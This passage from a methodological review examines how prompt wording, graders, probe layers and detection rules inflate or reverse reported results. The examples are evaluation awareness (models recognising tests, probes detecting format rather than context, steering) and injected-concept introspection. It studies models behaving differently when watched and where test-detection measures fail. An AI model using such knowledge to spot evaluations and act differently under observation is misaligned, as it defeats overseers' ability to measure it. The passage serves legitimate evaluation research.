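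Keeping the maximum favours rules that detect the capability more often when it is present (a high t), but also rules that wrongly count it more often when it is absent (a high f). Suppose a strict rule counts 80% of real cases and 2% of the others, while a lenient rule counts 95% and 30%. If the capability is present in 30% of cases, the strict rule gives a score of 25.4% and the lenient rule gives 49.5%. The evaluator publishes the higher score, which is nearly 20 points above the truth. If the capability is present in 90% of cases, the lenient rule gives 88.5%, slightly below the truth. False positives can occur only where the capability is absent, so they inflate the scores of rare or missing capabilities most.

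This kind of inflation is part of the spread, not the noise. Only negative controls will reveal it, because a lenient rule is lenient on new items too. A retest will therefore confirm the rule's high score, and a larger test will only make the rule more certain to produce the maximum.

Such searches are easy when a model does the grading, because each wording of the grader's instructions is a new detection rule. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 versions of the instructions for a grading model, GPT-4o-mini, and used them to score four chat models of similar ability. They left the four models' own prompts unchanged. Some versions consistently gave all four models higher scores, and the ranking of the models changed in 36% of the versions. The comparison had no independent record of which answers deserved credit, so it shows that leniency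 varies with the grader's instructions, but not which versions graded incorrectly.

Checking each grader against human labels is an improvement, but the selection problem returns if the evaluator also uses those labels to choose a grader. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a researcher who tries several annotation prompts on one labelled dataset and keeps the one with the highest agreement will overestimate that agreement. An evaluator who picks her grader this way needs a second set of labels to measure its accuracy. Agreement also combines missed cases and false positives in one number, so she still has to report the false positive rate separately.

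### Evidence that spread differs between tasks

Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes to the format of prompts containing worked examples could alter the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 points on some tasks, according to a summary by Maia Polo and colleagues. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues proposed that evaluators report the performance spread, meaning the difference between the best and the worst format. The 76-point figure is an extreme among many tasks and older models, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect today.

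The gap between the best and worst scores is also a poor estimate of the real spread, because noise affects both ends. Xu and colleagues point out that selection inflates scores near the top of a ranking and deflates those near the bottom. If ten equally good protocols are each tested on 200 items with independent noise, the highest and lowest scores will differ by almost 11 points on average.

This matters for the main result of Maia Polo and colleagues, who tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points, but the differences were much smaller when averaged over all subjects. With about 250 questions per subject and an accuracy of 60%, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would differ by about 16 points if their errors were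 independent, and by about 10 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The 10-point range within subjects may therefore be mostly noise, or it may reflect templates that help in some subjects and hurt in others.

Noise cannot explain the gap on the rhyming task in the same way. Tasks in that benchmark have between 26 and 100 items, and Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 240 paraphrases per task. If all the paraphrases were equally good, with an accuracy near 16%, noise would raise the highest score by roughly 10 to 20 points, far less than the observed gap of 57 or more. This task is still difficult to compare with others because Mizrahi and colleagues wrote different paraphrases for each task. In one of their three benchmarks, they also added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt, which may have reduced the spread there.

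Kamal, Patwary and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026). They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families two kinds of multiple-choice question: objective questions with a correct answer, and opinion questions from political and values surveys. They changed the wording, layout, answer labels or option order, and measured consistency as the share of a question's versions on which a model gave its most common answer. Consistency averaged 0.849 on objective questions and 0.787 on opinion questions.

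| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The difference in stability between opinion and objective questions depends heavily on the type of change. Opinion questions would look about as stable as objective ones if an evaluator only swapped synonyms, but clearly less stable if the evaluator changed the layout. Fragility therefore depends on the pool of protocols, and two capabilities are comparable only if the evaluator varies the same things for both.

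The results for option order need some caution. If the researchers compared the content of the chosen options, consistency cannot be lower than accuracy, because the correct answer is one of the answers they counted. A consistency of 0.485 would then mean that the models answered fewer than half of the objective questions correctly after the options moved, which would be surprisingly poor on tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. The paper explains how the researchers converted substituted labels back to the original options but is less explicit about shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same content in its new position would count as inconsistent.

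Even without this doubt, consistency measures how stable answers are, not how much scores are inflated. Suppose two prompts each produce 70% accuracy, but the model gets partly different questions right under each. Its consistency is low, but the protocol spread is zero. The disagreement does increase the noise part, because it lowers the correlation between the prompts' errors. High consistency is more informative, since the accuracy of two prompts cannot differ by more than the share of questions on which their answers differ. Opinion survey questions also have no correct answers, so an evaluator has no score to maximise. The study supports the general idea that spread depends on the kind of question, but its figures do not estimate how much a search inflates scores.

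### The missing measurement

A direct test of the claim would measure the gap between maximum and average performance for several capabilities, using the same prompts, scaffolds and detection rules for all of them. No published study appears to have done this. The closest, *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025), varied only the prompts. It tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Italian language tasks. It used the same six kinds of prompt template for every multiple-choice task, adapting the wording to each. The templates differed in whether they described the task, whether they listed the possible answers, and whether they were phrased as a question or a statement.

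Without worked examples in the prompt, the highest score exceeded the average by 7.6 points on textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and by 12.2 points on sentiment analysis, averaged over the six models and calculated from the published scores. Most of the entailment gap is probably real, because the test has 400 items and, by the noise formula, luck accounts for only about 1.3 of the 7.6 points.

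The gaps differ even more when the comparison includes two more tasks. The next table shows the gaps for one of the six models, again calculated from the published scores.

| Task, one model without worked examples | Average of six templates | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 61.0 | 68.3 | 7.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | 60.1 | 71.4 | 11.3 |
| Admission tests | 41.9 | 68.6 | 26.7 |
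| Frequently asked questions | 48.5 | 87.8 | 39.3 |

On the last two tasks, the scores fall into two separate groups, depending on whether the template listed the possible answers. The model scored 67% or more on the admission tests with the list and 33% or less without it. On the frequently asked questions, it scored 80% or more with the list and about 31% without it. Leaving out the list changes the problem, because the model no longer sees the alternatives and the software only checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. The scoring formula also automatically gives longer answers lower probabilities, and correcting for length reduces the gap on the frequently asked questions from 39.3 to 29.1 points.

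These results show that similar templates can produce very different gaps on different tasks, but not that the ranking of tasks by gap size is stable. Sentiment analysis was the more fragile capability when the prompts contained no examples. When Magnini and colleagues added a few worked examples, the average gaps shrank and became nearly equal, at 4.3 points for entailment and 4.5 for sentiment analysis.

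The model also affects the spread. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when prompts included worked examples. They tracked how much combinations of words in the question contributed to a model's preference for the correct answer, but did not measure accuracy. Most of the important contributions changed noticeably between templates even when the final answer stayed the same, so these changes need not produce any spread in scores.

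In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) found larger effects in some of the stronger models they tested. They ran ten models on questions about images and videos with 61 prompts, and accuracy shifted by up to 15%. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than the open ones. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to closer attention to instructions. The result need not contradict Qin and colleagues, who made only minor changes to their templates. One of the 61 prompts tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and a model that follows instructions well should do worse under it. Including such a prompt lowers the average and widens the spread, so the model would look more fragile even if its answers to ordinary requests were stable.

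## How much does evidence of evaluation awareness depend on the protocol?

Models can appear to recognise tests almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on how researchers measure evaluation awareness. Some researchers ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Others train a probe on the model's activations, look for remarks about testing in its output, or check whether its behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a test.

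### Asking models to sort transcripts

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. According to Devbunova, frontier models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans.

These figures depend on the kind of transcript. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for the chat conversations alone: 0.819 for humans, 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.760 for GPT-4.1. Humans scored about 0.10 lower on chat than on the full collection, so the other transcripts, which include agents working with tools, were probably easier to sort. Their lead over the best model also shrank, from about 0.09 to at most 0.03. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen,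 Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clues in this collection included test vocabulary, unusually formal exchanges and tools for submitting an answer. An evaluator who wanted a high score would choose transcripts with more of these clues.

The question may also affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking "Does this look like a test?" introduces the idea of a test. But mentioning a test doesn't reliably raise scores. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 open models in advance that they were being tested, AUROC fell in 21 of them and rose in 14, with changes from −0.102 to +0.077. The best wording for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

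### Probes and the format of test prompts

Probes use a model's activations instead of its answers. Nguyen and colleagues built theirs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of contrasting examples. In one set of pairs, both versions ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, but one is followed by "yes" and the other by "no". Subtracting the average activations of one version from those of the other gives a direction. A new prompt's score depends on how far its activations point in that direction.

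Training on six sets of examples at each of 80 layers produced 480 probes. The best layer for each set was chosen using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), and the reported AUROCs, between 0.642 and 0.829, come from the same prompts. Random probes averaged 0.517, but they were tested only at the layer chosen for the trained probe and did not get their own choice of the 80 layers.

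The SAD prompts cause a larger problem. Half are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and half are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the halves with an AUROC of 0.993 using only counts of the words in each prompt. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and similar words indicated a user. Noël trained this classifier on SAD labels, which Nguyen and colleagues did not use for most of their probes, so comparing it directly with those probes would be unfair. Still, the result shows that a high score on these prompts requires no awareness of being tested.

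Devbunova tested this alternative explanation by varying format and context separately. She assembled four groups of prompts:

| Context and format | Source | Flagged by standard probe (%) | Flagged by second probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, conversational | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
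| Real use, conversational | ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real use, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was trained, as is usual, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Its false positive rate is 0% if the negative controls are conversational and 94.5% if they look like benchmark questions. Its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 98.8 percentage points in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

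Neither length nor tone explains the result. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups, and when she had the user requests rewritten in a formal academic style without the benchmark layout, the probe flagged almost none of them. The size of the effect did depend on how carefully she prepared the control. Some early rewrites contained accidental answers, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the requests until she removed them.

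### What the second probe learned

Devbunova trained the second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. False alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and she concludes that the probe had learned to recognise context. But all the real-use prompts in its training data began as ShareGPT conversations, and all the test prompts came from four benchmarks. She scored the probe on a held-out 20% of the prompts, which came from the same sources, so a probe that had learned which dataset a prompt came from would score just as well. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote all the rewritten requests, and the probe could have learned to recognise its style.

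The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, without the question that made it a test item, so very little in the text indicates a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts.

A better check would use test prompts from datasets that the probe had never encountered. Devbunova came close to this by running both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as tests, although a probe that recognised tests in general should have flagged at least some. The result isn't decisive, since a real user could also send a bare harmful request, but it suggests that the second probe had learned to tell particular sources apart. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception datasets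 as tests.

The experiment tests only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger model might represent the context more clearly, and a more complex classifier might detect it in this model. Devbunova claims only that the standard probe fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

Devbunova's result also may not apply to probes built from contrasting pairs, which are trained without benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues tried such probes on her prompts with ten Gemma models. At the best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, so some signal may remain after the format control. Averaged over all layers, however, AUROC ranged from 0.459 to 0.601.

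### Direct questions under the same control

Nayan and colleagues also asked open models directly. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of 37 models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622. This figure belongs to a different model, Gemma3-1B-Instruct, although models of that size had been close to chance on the chat transcripts. Comparing each model with itself is more informative, and several that had done well fell to chance or below:

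| Model | AUROC, chat transcripts | AUROC, format separated from context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct correctly labelled over 90% of benchmark questions but almost none of the user requests written in the same format. They were relying on format, much as the standard probe had.

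The drop probably exaggerates the failure, because the conversational test prompts are again the opening lines from MuTual. Suppose a model recognised every benchmark question as a test and every user request as real use, but could not tell the MuTual lines from user requests. Its AUROC would be 0.75 if the groups were of equal size. A score of 0.622 is weak, but the highest score a model could reasonably achieve may be well below 1.

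The same paper shows how much the detection rule matters when the evidence is a change in behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench, first unchanged and then with four framings, such as a statement that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. Of the 140 resulting comparisons, one showed a statistically significant change in compliance when a keyword rule judged the responses, and 21 did when a grading model judged them. Both rules put average compliance with the unchanged requests at about 18%, so an evaluator who checked only that condition would have thought them interchangeable. Under the "real situation" framing, the keyword rule still gave 17.3%, while the grading model gave 12.2%.

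Neither count directly measures evaluation awareness. The "real situation" framing lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, as scored by the grading model, and mentioning a grader lowered it by 4.8. If models refuse more because they believe they are being tested, the two framings should have had opposite effects. It seems more likely that both simply make models more cautious.

To see whether their experiments measured one underlying capability, Nayan and colleagues calculated six scores for each model and correlated them. In the only significant correlation of the 15 (−0.79), models that sorted chat transcripts better changed their behaviour less under the HarmBench framings. Scores for sorting chat transcripts correlated at just −0.18 with scores for sorting the format-controlled prompts, and at −0.11 with the best probe score.

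The measures may still be related despite these weak correlations. Many models scored close to chance on the format-controlled prompts, so differences in rank there may mean little. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results are a reason not to use a model's rank on one measure to predict its rank on another.

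### Evidence for a stable internal signal

Nayan and colleagues also present evidence that a model can keep an internal representation of the context even when its answers become unreliable. When they added instructions to the SAD prompts, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at sorting them fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A logistic-regression probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every version.

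This is not strong evidence, because the changes left the surface differences between the two halves of SAD in place. In the versions used for this comparison, the researchers added the same text to every prompt, such as a required answer format or an opening statement that the assistant was being tested. They kept the original wording, including the word differences that gave Noël's classifier an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe that relied on vocabulary would also have kept working. The result covers only one model, and a probe based on the difference between average activations stayed near chance.

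Steering provides a different kind of evidence. It adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and lowered its AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction of the same strength left it at 0.685. Steering the opposite way lowered AUROC to 0.601, but this result is less convincing because a random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608.

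### Internal signals and written remarks

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with what models wrote. They built the probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. They tested whether the probes could separate real user requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

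Matching the training pairs removes format as a shortcut in building the probe, but the test prompts still differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues report that random probes had AUROCs near 0.5. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the AUROCs of a direction and its opposite add up to 1, so the average over many random directions will be close to 0.5 whatever the data. In Nemotron3-49B, the result also depended on how they read the activations. Using the last token gave a signal only in the earliest layers. Averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the probe separated the prompts but ranked them in the wrong order.

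The written evidence was much weaker. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 outputs per model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing an answer because of a suspected test). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The grader was instructed to choose the lower category when uncertain, so Heidari and colleagues treat the percentages scoring above 0 as lower bounds.

They then regraded the Qwen3 and Olmo3 outputs with looser instructions, which used a scale from 0 to 100 and dropped the rule about uncertainty. The share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67% for the Olmo3 models trained beyond the base version, but fell from about 5% to 3% for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B commented on tests more often than Olmo3-7B Think, a version trained to reason before answering, under the strict instructions, but Olmo3-7B Think appeared to do so almost 20 times as often as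 Qwen3-8B under the loose ones.

The loose grader seems to have counted many false positives. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that the loose grader had scored at 75 or more and the strict grader at zero. Only four explicitly referred to evaluation, and most of the others discussed the model's given role or instructions. An evaluator who kept the higher count would therefore have chosen the worse rule. The researchers did not check either grader against human judgements, and their published rates come only from MASK prompts, so they give no false positive rate for ordinary requests.

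The probe did poorly at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Across all models and layers, the correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, roughly what random directions produced. But when nearly all grades are zero, any probe has little variation to predict.

Steering along the probe direction nevertheless changed what models wrote. Heidari and colleagues tried it on four of the models at many layers and strengths. The largest increase in the average grade was about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B Think and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B Think. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and some settings produced empty outputs. Because these increases are the largest found in a search over settings, they show how strong the effect can be rather than its typical size. They also don't show that the models use this direction without steering.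 Adding a direction built from prompts about evaluators could make a model write about evaluation even if it otherwise wouldn't.

### Best layers and larger models

Testing a probe at every layer and reporting the best one is a small best-of-protocol search for each model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. For each model they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, and concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They picked the best layer using the same SAD prompts they used for the published score. Larger models generally have more layers, which gave them more chances of a high score by luck. The measure also gives a layer credit for ranking the prompts backwards, which makes a high score by luck even more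 likely.

The advantage of picking the best layer is fairly small, because neighbouring layers give similar results. Noël estimates that the 15 models had the equivalent of 4 to 45 independent layers. For a useless probe tested on 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of AUROC is about 0.03. The best layer's AUROC would then differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 with 4 independent layers and about 0.07 with 45.

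Noël estimated how much layer selection inflated each model's score and subtracted that amount. The inflation made up about 30% of the typical score but hardly increased with model size, so removing it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Layer selection therefore did not create the trend, but even the original correlation leaves almost two-thirds of the variation between models unexplained, which makes it a weak basis for forecasts.

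The choice of layer matters much more for how aware a single model appears. Nayan and colleagues published both the highest and the mean AUROC across layers for 36 model variants on SAD. Averaging their scores over the variants gives 0.73 for the best layer and 0.53 for the mean across layers. The mean is not a fair estimate of what a model represents, because the information may exist at only some layers, and layers that rank the prompts backwards cancel out others. But the best layer's score alone doesn't show whether the signal is widespread or confined to a few layers.

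The trend with size is less certain for other reasons. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis after finding that these models did not fit the pattern, and cited reports that they had been trained on benchmark data. Manek (2026) included Qwen in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no sign that it had memorised the SAD prompts. With more sizes per family, the simple trend disappeared. The best-layer AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion for the Gemma 2 models, and rose and fell irregularly with size for the Qwen 2.5 models.

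Manek also asked the models directly, and the model that appeared most aware depended on the method. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score of the 11 models, 0.873, but its answers were right only 50.8% of the time, and only 60% of its responses were usable. Gemma 2 2B answered most accurately, at 77.0%.

Noël then showed that the wording used to build the probe can reverse the trend. Noël paired each of six descriptions of an evaluation with each of six descriptions of real use, and applied all 36 pairs to the same tasks and the same four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. One description of an evaluation gave +0.94 when paired with a description of an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when paired with a description of a private everyday chat.

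The trends were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the SAD prompts, although correlations over four models are normally too unstable to interpret. The choice of test items therefore does not explain the reversals. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Tests on two other model families also produced trends in both directions, although most were positive. More test items would not solve this problem, because the wordings rank the models differently.

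### Conclusions from one detection rule alone

Each row of this table gives one result and the conclusion that a reader might draw without seeing the others.

| Detection rule | Result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model sorts transcripts (Needham and colleagues) | AUROC of about 0.83, against 0.92 for humans | Frontier models recognise tests nearly as well as people do |
| Model sorts prompts with format separated from context (Nayan and colleagues) | Best AUROC of 0.622 | Open models can barely recognise tests |
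| Standard probe with conversational controls (Devbunova) | Flags 98.8% of benchmark questions and 0% of user requests | The model represents the difference almost perfectly |
| Same probe with controls in benchmark format (Devbunova) | Flags 94.5% of rewritten user requests | The probe detects format |
| Probe at the best layer (Heidari and colleagues) | AUROC above 0.7 in all six models | All the models distinguish tests from real use |
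| Strict grading of outputs (Heidari and colleagues) | At least 93.9% of outputs score zero | Models rarely notice tests |
| Loose grading of outputs (Heidari and colleagues) | 57% to 67% of outputs from further-trained Olmo3 models score above zero | These models notice tests most of the time |
| Keyword rule for compliance (Nayan and colleagues) | 1 of 140 framing effects is significant | Mentioning a test or real use makes no difference |
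| Grading model for compliance (Nayan and colleagues) | 21 of 140 framing effects are significant | Framing changes the behaviour of some models |
| Best-layer probe compared across sizes (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Score rises with model size | Larger models are more aware of tests |

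## How much does evidence of introspection depend on the protocol?

Unlike researchers who test evaluation awareness, those who test introspection can put a known state into the model, so they know whether a report about it is true. They still have to decide where to put the state, how strong to make it, how to ask about it and which answers to accept. Depending on these decisions, published detection rates range from under 1% to more than 50%.

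### The injected-concept test

For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations at the end of a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

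He multiplied the vector by a number called the injection strength. At low strengths, the model usually denied noticing anything. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. For example, an injection of "dust" led the model to mention a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Still stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at strength 2, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A second model graded the replies by the four conditions described earlier, which include naming the right concept and claiming detection before mentioning it. Without injections, Claude's production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials, though their actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

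The 20% is a best-of-protocol score. Lindsey tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the success rate of the best combination, measured on the same trials used to select it. If each combination had one trial per word, the standard error at 20% would be 5.7 points, so luck could have added several points. Two other results suggest that it added little. The same layer also gave the best results in a separate experiment, in which the model had to name an injected word and copy out an unrelated sentence. With a variant of the prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was 18% in 50 trials.

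A larger change to the question mattered much more. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining injections, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies (4%) suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Counting affirmative answers therefore gives an effect of 22 percentage points, while requiring some sign of the concept gives almost none. Lindsey acknowledges that he used only one or a few prompts in each experiment and that the results probably depend on the choice of prompt.

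### Twenty-four prompts for one model

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, varied the prompt systematically. Their main subject was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept while the model processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the question. The exchange's text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect the concept only through intermediate results stored from that text, which transformers reuse when they process later text.

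They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model correctly answers "yes" in injected cases and how often it correctly answers "no" in uninjected cases. Chance is 50%.

The 24 prompts combined four questions with six choices of background text. The direct question was about an injected thought, much like Lindsey's. The second question wrongly told the model that the researchers had changed its weights by finetuning. The vague question was "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", and the poetic one asked whether anything was "echoing". One background choice was no text at all. The others were meaningless Latin filler, a poetic passage about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, a history of introspection in human psychology,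 and a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 42% to 84%, and the vague question with Latin filler scored highest. A score below 50% means the model was less likely to say yes after an injection than without one. The direct question without background text scored 50.1%, because the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document about AI introspection, the same question scored 69.6%, because the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

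Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show the 24 scores only in charts, but they give an average for the 16 prompts that left out the gardening and psychology texts. Across these, an injection raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61%. The winning prompt's 84% corresponds to a rise of 68 points, so an evaluator who published only that prompt would report an effect more than three times the average.

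Almost all of this difference is probably protocol spread rather than luck. The researchers measured probabilities directly, which avoided the noise of sampling replies. They also averaged each prompt's score over the same nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector.

The paper's results differ between versions, which is a reason for some caution. In an earlier version, which covered 16 prompts, the highest-scoring prompt was a different one, the vague question with the poetic passage, at 88%. In the revised version, the prompt with the same labels produces a rise of 45.1 points, to only about 73%. Some detail of the setup probably changed between the two versions.

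The highest-scoring question may also be easier for a reason that has little to do with introspection. Injecting "music" makes music more prominent in the model's processing, so the model could truthfully say that a concept seems salient without noticing the interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection. The direct question requires more than reporting salience, and its best score was about 70%. An evaluator who kept only the highest score would also be switching to a weaker definition of the capability.

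It is unclear why these prompts differ so much. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that post-training may have taught the model to deny having internal states and that the vague question avoids triggering this denial. Background text clearly mattered with the direct question, where the document about AI introspection worked best. Latin filler also did well with the vague question, which shows that a prompt can work without telling the model anything useful.

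The evidence also depends on which layer the answer is read from. The logit lens method converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into word probabilities. With the direct question, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last few. An evaluator reading those intermediate layers would find a strong signal in a model that usually denies noticing anything. However, the model does not answer from these layers, so the signal is evidence of what it represents, not of what it will report.

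### The same prompts in larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger models, with three versions of each vector. The table shows balanced accuracy for the direct question.

| Background text (balanced accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 55 | 75.2 |
| Document about AI introspection | 69.6 | 88.6 | 37.9 |

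Llama scores highest of the three models without the document and lowest with it. The document made Llama say yes on 97% of trials without an injection, and Llama's balanced accuracy implies that it said yes on only about 73% of trials with one. A "yes" from Llama was therefore slight evidence against an injection, yet the 73% detection rate would look impressive if an evaluator published it alone.

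The best prompt also differed between models. Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.6% when the question wrongly mentioned finetuning and the background text was the poetic passage. The same combination scored no more than 61% on the 32B model. A prompt that scores best on one model may therefore score poorly on another, which is a reason to test it on models that were not used in the search.

Negative results depend on the prompt too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reported in 2026 that Qwen2.5-72B did not reproduce the effect in their setup. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found only weak detection when they asked the direct question with no background text. Adding any of the five texts, including the one on gardening, raised balanced accuracy to between 79% and 94%, so the improvement did not require an explanation of introspection.

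### Does the injection itself make the model say yes?

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and trials without an injection would not reveal this. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no such effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise found that injections changed the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points under the direct question.

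On questions about which the model was less certain, however, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", an injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these changes were larger than the change on the introspection question, but not when the prompt included the document about AI introspection.

As a control, the researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same size. The noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. But under the vague question with the poetic passage, noise raised it by 10.9 points and concepts by 45.1, so about a quarter of the effect under that prompt could come from any disturbance of that size.

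In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used controls that more closely resemble the introspection question. They gave Lindsey's prompt to two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths. Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30, and Llama's ranged from 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model claimed detection without an injection, but they ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

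The detection rates include only coherent replies, so strong injections that produced garbled text did not count as failures. The rates for Llama also exclude injection strengths at which even the best layer's detection rate was below 25%. Excluding strengths because of their low detection rates raises Llama's published rates.

In the most revealing control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen or Llama while showing it a transcript about another model, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves. At those layers, a model's claim to detect an injected thought may reflect only a tendency to answer yes to such questions.

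They then concentrated on layers where the models rarely made such claims about others. Even there, some bias remained. At layer 30 and strength 6, the highest they used for Qwen, the model claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for injected thoughts at the same layer, so this bias does not explain the whole effect. But the controls suggest that the raw detection rate includes many answers unrelated to introspection.

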